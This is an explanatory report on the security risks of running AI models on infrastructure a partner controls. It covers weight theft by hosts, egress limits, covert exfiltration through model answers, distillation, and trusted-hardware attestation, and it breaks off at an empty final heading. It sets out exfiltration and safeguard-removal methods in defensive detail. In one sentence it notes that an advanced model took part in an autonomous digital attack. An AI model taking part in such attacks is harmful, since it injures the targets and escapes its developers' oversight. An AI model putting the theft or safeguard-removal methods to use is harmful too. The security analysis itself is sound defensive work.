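# Security Risks of Deploying AI Systems Inside a Partner's Infrastructure

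## What does it mean to run an AI system inside a partner's infrastructure?

An AI developer runs its system inside a partner's infrastructure when it deploys the model on machines, networks or premises that another organisation controls. The term also covers sending the developer's own engineers, or an agent (an AI system that acts through tools and accounts), into that environment. The developer is the vendor, and whoever owns or operates the machines is the host. The host is often the customer, but it can also be a cloud company, a testing firm or a foreign data-centre operator. Both sides take on risk, because the host could access the vendor's most valuable files and the vendor's software runs inside the host's systems.

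Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, became a host for an OpenAI model in 2025. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* in April 2026. OpenAI had earlier planned to install o1 or another model from the same series, in partnership with Microsoft, according to its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

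The briefcase detail comes from Vox, but both parties have confirmed the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes Venado as a shared resource for Los Alamos and its two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

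A few briefcases can hold a frontier model because a trained model is, physically, a set of files. The model weights are the numbers that the developer's computers learned in training. One layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a second list of weights *b* and passes the result through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

A large model chains many steps of this kind to turn a prompt into an answer, a process called inference. Training may take months on an enormous cluster, but anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers training produces) and knows the order of the operations can run it on far less hardware. They can also train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

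A processor needs a model's weights to compute with them. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, states that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. The vendor wants to hide the weights from everyone else, and the customer wants to do the same with its data, but both have to be on the same machine, which belongs to the partner.

### The forms of placement

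The forms of deployment below are ordered roughly by how much the vendor gives up, from least to most. The order is only rough because a vendor can keep its weights secure on its own systems and still expose its staff or the customer's network.

When the vendor hosts the model on its own servers, the customer sends requests over a network and gets answers back, and the weights stay on those servers. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to US government work in August 2026 through a service of this type, ChatGPT Enterprise. The service is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud products. However, large vendors rent much of their computing capacity, so a customer who deals only with the vendor may well be using a cloud company's machines.

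A cloud company that supplies the servers runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In an ordinary deployment, the company can read anything in the machine's memory, as the Canadian AI company Cohere explains in its *Security Model*. Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs the model in a hardware-protected area of the server that the operator is not supposed to be able to read.

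Classified work can also run in a cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for the Pentagon. OpenAI declined to put models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field. It says it chose the cloud because it can run and update its own classifiers there, the programs that screen requests and answers, and so check for itself whether the department keeps to the agreed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is the vendor's own account, and it does not specify how much of the classified traffic OpenAI's staff may inspect.

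When an AI system runs on the customer's premises, the customer has physical access to the machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives two examples: SpaceXAI and Dell protect SpaceXAI's weights on Dell systems that companies run themselves, and the speech-recognition company Deepgram works with the security firm Fortanix to do the same for voice models in regulated industries. In the design that NVIDIA promotes, the weights arrive encrypted. A separate service releases the decryption key only after attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of the software it is running.

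An air-gapped network, such as Venado's, has no connection to outside networks. Someone has to carry in any new classifier or model version and carry out any record of use. Any oversight the vendor keeps has to go through people. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports OpenAI's statement that researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety. An air-gapped network can extend beyond a single room. Scientists at Livermore, near San Francisco, also use Venado, so its isolated network presumably spans several sites.

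A vendor that leases a data centre abroad can control all the software while another government controls the land, the grid connection and the courts. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025, is close to this arrangement. The Emirati company G42 builds the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

An agent with accounts in the customer's network exposes the customer rather than the vendor. Its weights may never leave the vendor's servers, but it can use its login to access the customer's mail, files or code. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives each such agent an identity in the customer's directory alongside those of employees.

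A deployment can also include the vendor's staff. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provides for "forward-deployed" engineers with security clearances who help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. Engineers who work in a customer's building bring expertise and often credentials, but someone could also bribe, deceive or detain them.

### Who controls what

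NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control of a system on a customer's premises among the platform operator, the vendor and the customer. The platform operator, who is often the customer, controls the bare machine, its firmware, the network and the storage. The vendor decides what goes into the software package that starts inside the protected area and under what conditions the weights may be decrypted. The customer decides which data go in and how long anyone may keep the logs. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the vendor runs the key-release service or contracts someone to run it. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, that service records the key, the request and the policy version for each decision.

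The table extends this division to the other forms and shows the usual arrangement, though a contract can change any entry. "Keys" means the keys that decrypt the weights or, for agents and staff, the accounts and passes they need.

| Form of placement | Power and building | Hardware | Operating system | Keys | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own servers | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
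| Cloud company's servers | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company for the machine, vendor for its virtual machine | Vendor | Vendor for the service, cloud company for the machine | Vendor for the model, cloud company for firmware |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Customer | Customer for the machine, vendor for the protected package | Vendor or its delegate if the weights arrive encrypted, otherwise customer | Customer | Vendor for the model, customer for firmware |
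| Air-gapped network | Customer | Customer | Customer | Usually customer | Customer | Customer, from files that the vendor delivers |
| Leased data centre abroad | Landlord, under the host state's law | Vendor or landlord | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Agent with accounts | Vendor for the model, customer for the network | Vendor for the model, customer for the network | Vendor for the model, customer for the network | Customer issues and revokes accounts | Vendor for the model, customer for the accounts | Vendor |
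| Vendor staff on site | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer issues passes and accounts | Customer | Staff install, customer approves |

Once the system runs outside the vendor's own servers, whoever operates the machine can always stop it. NVIDIA concedes that, in its own design, the operator can power the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the software, and encryption prevents none of these. The host's control has affected users of Venado. The laboratory had always intended to move the machine to a secure network, and Vox reported that the move cut off several research projects that were under way.

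The vendor has the most to gain from controlling the decryption keys. If its model runs in a customer's building, the vendor cannot control the power or the hardware, but it may still be able to decide whether the weights become readable there, as long as the hardware protection holds.

### Why customers want the model close

Vendors generally prefer to serve a model from machines they run themselves, which keeps the weights on their own systems. Customers have several reasons to ask for the model to run elsewhere, some stronger than others.

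The most common reason given for this kind of deployment is data confidentiality. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for protected deployment says that companies want to process data in environments they control, whether a cloud account or their own data centers. It compares three options. An online service protects the vendor's property, a model with openly published weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's privacy, and confidential computing (the hardware-protected area described above) protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware for confidential computing, so the comparison also promotes its own product. Confidentiality alone is a fairly weak reason to own the machines, since Cohere offers protection from both itself and the cloud company on rented ones.

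The law can leave a partner less choice about where the model runs. NVIDIA names financial services, healthcare and the public sector as regulated industries that are adopting large models, and some rules in these industries limit where data may go or who may handle it. In the extreme case, secrecy rules bar scientists at Los Alamos from sending classified weapons data to a commercial service, so the model has to run where the data is kept.

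Response time matters less than people tend to assume. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to each round trip. Users won't notice this in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The delay matters when a program makes many calls one after another (fifty add at least a second) or when a machine on a production line has to react at once.

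Another reason to run a system locally is continuity. A local system keeps working when the internet link fails or the vendor's service goes down. A customer with its own machines also doesn't depend on a metered connection whose price may change, and NVIDIA lists predictable cost among the attractions of running locally. But a system that needs a key from the vendor's service each time it starts still partly depends on that service. A hospital that wants continuity would need to know whether the system can restart during an outage.

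### Trust boundaries and threat models

A trust boundary encloses everything allowed to handle secrets in readable form. In Cohere's service, it encloses the program that runs the model, along with the customer's prompts and the answers while the program is processing them. The machine's main operating system, the hypervisor, the network and the operator's tools are outside the boundary. They can move the traffic but have access only to ciphertext.

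Cohere's customers no longer need to trust Cohere or the cloud company with their prompts, but they do need to trust the makers of the processors, Intel's service for checking attestation reports, and some low-level firmware whose source code they cannot inspect.

A threat model states what a design protects, which attackers it protects against, what those attackers can do, and which threats it excludes. NVIDIA's threat model covers the weights, the keys and the contents of the protected memory. It considers attackers with privileged access to the infrastructure, such as an administrator who tries to read the memory or a thief who copies the disk. It excludes a malicious software package from the vendor, flaws in the program that runs the model, an application that logs the customer's data, and a corrupt administrator at the key-release service. It also excludes physical attacks and side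 channels, which are leaks through timing or power use.

The exclusion of physical attack matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. In a well-guarded cloud data centre, few people can get near a particular machine with a probe. But on the customer's premises, the vendor is hiding the weights from the customer, who has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes. The same document therefore gives a vendor less assurance on the customer's premises than in a cloud data centre.

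### What each side puts at risk

The vendor's main asset is the model's weights, but it also risks losing the model's design, the code that serves it, the licensing logic and the safeguards against misuse. If the vendor has built or leased a site, the machines there are also at risk, as are any staff it sends to a host. The host risks its data, its network and, over time, its ability to work without the system. At Los Alamos, the data include the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

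Each party can harm the other. NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers. NVIDIA sells protective hardware, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with the control table, which shows that the infrastructure owner starts with more access than any outsider. A model provider could also ship a package that leaks the customer's data.

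An outside attacker can target either company, because a break-in at one may give access to the other. A host state can search premises, seize machines or order a local operator to cooperate, all without exploiting a software flaw. Sometimes the host and the host state are practically the same party, as at Los Alamos, where the US government owns the laboratory. In Abu Dhabi they are formally separate, and a contract with the operator does not bind the government behind it.

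The AI system itself is the remaining source of harm. Kelley noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached government users only weeks after one of the company's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. When a customer gives an agent an account, the agent may misuse its access even though neither company intends harm.

Three more terms describe how these parties can hurt or pressure one another. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter it or take something from it. A hostage is a person or asset within one party's reach whose loss would hurt another party, so the first party can extract concessions by threatening it. Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold, damage or seize something it needs.

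Suppose a vendor runs a data centre abroad and houses ten engineers nearby. The remote-maintenance login is part of the attack surface because a thief can use it secretly, without threatening anyone. The engineers are potential hostages because the host state could stop them at the airport until the vendor gives in to a demand. The vendor has leverage without needing a hostage, because the next version of the model is still in its home country and it can refuse to supply it to ministries that have come to rely on the model.

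## How could the owner of the machines steal the model?

The owner of the machines can copy a model's weights wherever they are unencrypted, or use the model's answers to train another model to imitate it. The owner already has the access needed for both, which an outside thief would have to break in to get.

### From delivery to the accelerator

The vendor sends the weights over a network or has someone carry them in on a drive, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. If the files arrive unencrypted, the administrator who receives them can keep a copy. A technician can clone the drive before installing it, and a state intelligence service can open the shipment at the border. Encryption makes those copies useless without the key, but a typical key is only 32 bytes long, small enough to leak through stray electrical or radio signals. RAND (2024) notes that many people consider a whole model too large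 to leak this way.

The host then puts the model's files on a disk or a storage server, where copying them is a routine task for administrators. Backups create more copies, and RAND lists forgotten, poorly guarded copies among the ways to gain access to a model. A technician who replaces a failed drive can leave with the old one, and a government agency can take the whole rack of servers.

When the service starts, the server loads the weights into its main memory and decrypts them if necessary. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can save the contents of that memory to a file. The server then sends the weights over a set of wires called the PCIe bus to the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that run the model. A technician can attach a device that records this traffic. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites Hermes, an attack that rebuilt a neural network without loss from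 recorded bus traffic alone. The weights usually cross the bus only at start-up, but the host can restart the machine at any time to make them cross again. A state intelligence service could plant a recorder before the server reaches the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation as a neglected threat.

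The weights stay in the accelerator's memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. For speed, serving programs store them in large contiguous blocks and read them in the same order for every answer. Because the layout is so regular, a thief who has only a raw dump of this memory, with no index to it, can work out where each layer begins and ends, and so recover the model.

Jain and colleagues describe several ways to get such a dump. An administrator of a neighbouring machine can alter its drivers and extract data while the bus is idle. An attack called TunnelS did this without interrupting the service. A technician can attach a probe. Another customer's GPU on the same high-speed links may also be able to read the memory, although Jain and colleagues claim only "potential visibility" there. Confidential computing reduces these risks, but it leaves the weights unencrypted in accelerator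 memory.

An air gap does not protect against the host's own staff, who work inside it. Foreign intelligence services can also cross one. RAND cites the security firm ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happen about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for leaks.

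### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing the security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence. They also divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker each should be able to stop.

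| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Access logs, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort (OC2) | Storage on servers only, keys in a managed system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware caps on output rate, confidential computing |
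| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

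The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's human-intelligence category includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. When a vendor places its model with a host, a thief could also approach the host's administrators, technicians and guards, whom the vendor neither hires nor vets. Even a careful employer can lose material to an insider. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

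RAND includes on-premises deployment among the five environments that need protection, but its security levels mostly describe thieves who have to avoid notice. When the thief is a state, RAND assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret. It warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations. A vendor that reaches SL4 at home can't assume that the same measures will protect the model from the government of the country where the machines are.

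### What developers and their hosts achieve now

No official register records which level each developer has reached, so the available figures are judgements by people who follow or work with the companies. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places them broadly at SL3, which would protect a model against criminals but not against a capable state. The essay also lists recent lapses, including one in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

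*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is consistent with that estimate. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. These would probably not rank so high if developers had solved the hardware problems of SL4. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that would profit from its recommendations, but the ranking came from the participants. IAPS similarly concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

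When a model's weights are stored in someone else's data centre, their security depends on that company as well as the developer. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this point about Anthropic the day it announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against "corporate espionage teams", and Amazon and Google already held copies in many of their data centres. Habryka argued that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could alter the access logs or redirect a new deployment to a machine of its choice, then read the weights out of memory. He thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a capable team, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

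Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. He also pointed to a policy update that excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka objected that this definition might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and other readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. He believed the company was well protected against people who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to handle the weights.

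Someone else in the discussion cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no mechanism for reading a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Nitro is a good defense against a curious employee but a weaker one against Amazon acting on its managers' orders, because the company designs the hardware and can work on it for as long as it likes. Habryka believed that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could extract the weights, but he offered no demonstration.

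The law may be the best protection against theft by a US cloud company. Its executives would risk prison for stealing from a customer, and the company would risk losing its whole cloud business. A customer that runs the model in its own building has no cloud business to lose, and a government that takes the weights on its own territory is unlikely to prosecute anyone for it.

### How an egress limit slows a theft

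Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so they can be protected in part by an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever the method.

Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It occupies 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time *T* needed to send it is its size divided by the transmission rate *r*:

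*T* = 8 × 10¹² / *r*

Transferring 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, a common speed between servers, and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

The vendor can't lower the cap indefinitely, because honest users need their answers. Suppose 1,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token takes up 4 bytes:

1,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1.6 million bits per second

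A cap below 1.6 Mbit/s would therefore interrupt the service. With a cap of 1.6 Mbit/s, a thief who took over the whole channel would need about 58 days to steal the model, and users would notice within seconds that their answers had stopped.

A patient thief would hide the weights inside normal answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate the number of days this takes:

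*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. In the example, without compression, a thief who controls 100 of the 1,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of each answer would need about 5,800 days, or 16 years, to steal the model.

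Compression shortens this considerably. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a short codebook, and then did the same with the remaining error. The compressed model performs poorly until the thief repairs it with further training, but that is acceptable to someone who hasn't paid for the original training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair training on a billion tokens, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6% lower.

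Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, measured from weights stored at about 16 bits each. The illustrative model already stores its weights at 8 bits, so compressing them to 1.15 bits per parameter would shrink it about sevenfold, to 144 GB. Stealing the model would then take 8 days instead of 58 using the whole channel, or a little over two years instead of 16 if the theft were hidden.

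It is uncertain whether large models compress as well. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter and repaired with much less training, scored 48.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on a test of a working, repaired copy.

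Each extra day gives the defender another chance to notice the theft. If the probability of detection is *p* per day, a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. With *p* at 1%, and ignoring complaints from users who are cut off, the 58-day theft succeeds 56% of the time, the 8-day theft 92% of the time, and the two-year theft almost never.

The defender can also compress the service's answers. Text compresses more easily than weights, so the service can then work under a lower cap. If the answers in the example shrank fourfold, the cap could fall to 0.4 Mbit/s, and stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 230 days, even using the whole channel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds checks that outgoing answers are consistent with what the model should have produced, and a rule that no message may leave the server unless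 a request came in.

Egress limits work poorly for services with bulky outputs. If the 1,000 users each watched generated video at 5 Mbit/s, legitimate traffic would reach 5 Gbit/s, enough to carry the whole model out in 27 minutes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore applies its hardware-enforced limit only where the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and harmful.

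Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it activated in May 2025, include egress controls. These limit the rate of outbound traffic and can block a transfer when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't that low yet. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic's report on the protections says they defend the weights against non-state attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company still enforced the limits at the network level in February 2026, whereas SL4 would require enforcing them in hardware.

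All these calculations assume that someone loyal to the vendor controls the outbound connection. Brown and colleagues exclude a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive. A host can do that and also raise the cap on outbound data, send traffic around the device that enforces it, or falsify the meter. The host can bypass even a hardware cap by laying another cable, since the capped cable is in its own building.

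The host may not need the network to steal the model. A pocket-sized drive can hold one terabyte, and a person who carries it out in ten minutes has moved data at about 13 Gbit/s. If the host only wants a second copy for itself, it can write one to the next rack without any data leaving the building.

### Copying the model through its answers

A host that can't read the weights can still question the model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Given a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer, made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce the loss

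*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁; *θ*)

where *q* is the probability that the student assigns to each next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer. Repeated over millions of answers, this transfers a good deal of the teacher's ability without revealing any of its weights.

Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the models they copy. Researchers have also used queries, through ordinary paid access, to extract one layer's weights from OpenAI models. When RAND asked experts about extracting a whole model this way, their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

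Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest alleged distillation campaigns on public record. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious in a single account. Fortune (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate and common method, but it objected to the false accounts and to use from regions where it doesn't offer Claude.

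Anthropic could count those accounts because the requests went through a service it controls. A vendor that controls the service can compare accounts, look for coordinated questions, limit how much each customer may ask and ban offenders. When the model runs on a customer's premises, the customer normally creates the user accounts and keeps the logs, so the vendor may see only a single licensed customer, or nothing if the network is air-gapped. Closer monitoring would also take away the privacy the customer wanted from running the model locally.

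A host could quickly match the scale of those campaigns. At 50,000 tokens a second and an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, the illustrative service could generate 16 million answers in less than four days. The answers would take up 64 GB at 4 bytes a token, but an egress limit wouldn't slow the host down, because it could train the student model in the same building. The vendor might cap the number of answers inside its own software, but a large organisation's legitimate use could look much the same as a distillation campaign.

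### What a stolen copy is worth

Someone with a stolen copy of the model escapes the vendor's monitoring, can train away the safeguards, and avoids the original training cost. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs only computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A host already has machines that run the model, and often the serving software too, so these requirements don't stop it, though they might stop a burglar who has no accelerators.

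Stealing the model does not give the thief the vendor's training data, research methods or next model. In one respect, weights are easier to protect than research methods. IAPS notes that nobody can memorise a terabyte, but an engineer can remember an idea and take it elsewhere. Thiergart says an important algorithmic secret may amount to a few lines of code.

A company that wants to sell a stolen model also risks exposure. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that identify where a copy came from, and found that they need few resources and are reasonably robust. A vendor could mark each host's copy differently and trace a leaked copy to its host. This would worry a company that answers to customers and courts, but it would worry a government ministry that runs its copy in secret much less.

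Models go out of date quickly, so a vendor might reasonably prefer to spend its money on the next model rather than spend heavily on preventing theft. OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-5.6 within fifteen months of the delivery to Los Alamos. If a vendor has a six-month lead and a rival needs 93 days to smuggle out its weights, half the lead has gone before the rival can use them.

Thiergart argues that security would still matter if Chinese developers caught up, because closely matched rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other. That is a good reason to protect a data centre, but relying on it partly concedes the point about theft. The objection is persuasive for a slow theft by a commercial competitor, but less so for a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons, because a newer release doesn't make the old one less dangerous. The objection also depends on the thief stealing only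 once, and a host that can copy one version can usually copy the next when the vendor delivers it.

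## Can trusted hardware keep the weights secret from the machine's owner?

Trusted hardware can keep the weights secret from an administrator who attacks through software, but current products don't reliably protect them from someone who can open the server, which a host that owns the building can do at any time. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used less than $1,000 of equipment to forge the proof of security on which the scheme depends.

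Hardware sold for confidential computing creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. A vendor that installs its model in a customer's building relies on the chip's manufacturer to protect the weights from people with physical access to the chip.

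### How the model gets its key

NVIDIA's reference architecture for self-hosted deployment, last updated in June 2026, describes how to run a vendor's encrypted model on a customer's own servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence of steps.

The vendor first builds a disk image containing a small operating system and the program that will run the model. It signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the decryption key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key management system, a server that stores keys and releases them when the conditions are met. In NVIDIA's sequence, this server is on the customer's premises.

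The host sets up the firmware, switches the GPUs into confidential mode and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. From then on, the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. The software is now running but has no usable model yet, because the weights on disk are still encrypted.

To get the key, the virtual machine has to prove what it is. At start-up, the processor computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. A program called the verifier sends a random number, and the processor answers with a signed report:

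*r* = Sign(*k*; *h*, *c*, *n*)

Here *h* is the fingerprint, *c* describes the firmware and security settings, *n* is the random number, and *k* is a signing key unique to that processor. Because *n* is new each time, the host can't reuse a report from before it tampered with the machine. The GPU produces its own signed report.

The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares *h* and *c* with values registered in advance. If everything matches, the key service sends the model key to the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how the key can cross the host's network safely. The protected software creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The key service then encrypts the model key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it, which prevents the host from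 reading the message it relays.

The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. According to the confidential-computing company Tinfoil (2026), the hardware encrypts main memory and the link between processor and GPU, and NVIDIA's Blackwell and later chips also encrypt the links between GPUs. The hardware does not encrypt the GPU's own memory. The software company Red Hat explains in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) that hardware firewalls protect a region of that memory instead.

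The table shows who holds each key while the system runs.

| Key | Purpose | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Decrypts the weights | Key service, under the vendor's policy, and the virtual machine once it has passed the checks |
| Memory key | Encrypts main memory | Processor |
| Processor's signing key | Signs the report on the virtual machine | Processor, with a certificate from Intel or AMD |
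| GPU's signing key | Signs the report on the GPU | GPU, with a certificate from NVIDIA |
| Link key | Encrypts traffic between processor and GPU | Virtual machine and GPU |
| Connection key | Encrypts prompts and answers on the network | Virtual machine |

If a check fails, the key service withholds the model key and the model does not start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists what should cause this, including a changed disk image, a different number of virtual processors, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate. The operator gets an error message that names the cause. The vendor can also disable the key, which makes the model fail at its next start.

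A check can fail by accident. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the customer's staff restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but this doesn't give them the key. If their repair changes a component that the report covers, the key service withholds the key until someone reviews and registers the new value. An overnight firmware update could therefore leave a customer without its model the next morning. On an air-gapped network, the operator also has to store the GPU's expected values in advance, because the verifier can't fetch them.

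### Where to put the key service

The scheme is only as secure as the server that stores the model key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the server's owner can decrypt the weights if it obtains the encrypted files and is restricted only by software-controlled policies. In NVIDIA's design, the customer has the encrypted files on its disks and may also own the key server.

NVIDIA's documents allow for a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and performs operations with them. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with the security firm Fortanix, in which the vendor controls the policy for the model key while the customer controls the infrastructure. These measures make theft harder, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator, and on a customer's premises that administrator might work for the customer.

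NVIDIA's version for containers, a lighter way of packaging software, has a similar weakness. The platform operator helps register the expected values that the verifier checks the machine against. If the customer is the platform operator, the vendor would need to check those values itself. Otherwise, the customer could get its own altered image registered as genuine.

The vendor could instead keep the key service in its own cloud account, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the most convenient place. But an intruder who takes over the account can rewrite the policy that controls who can use the key. In their Amazon example, the intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, grants themselves permission to use the key and decrypts the weights, without attacking any hardware. The vendor can avoid this risk by running the service on its own server, but it then has to build the service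 correctly and protect the service's connection to the model.

The key service can also run inside the protected area, so the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some protected virtual machines have no lasting storage for a secret, so the key service might have to run without interruption.

With a key server in its own building, a customer such as a hospital can restart its model when the internet connection fails, instead of waiting to reach the vendor's server. But the local server is also the easiest one for the hospital's own staff to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load, which would protect the key better but make unplanned restarts slower.

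### Flaws in the parts and mistakes in the assembly

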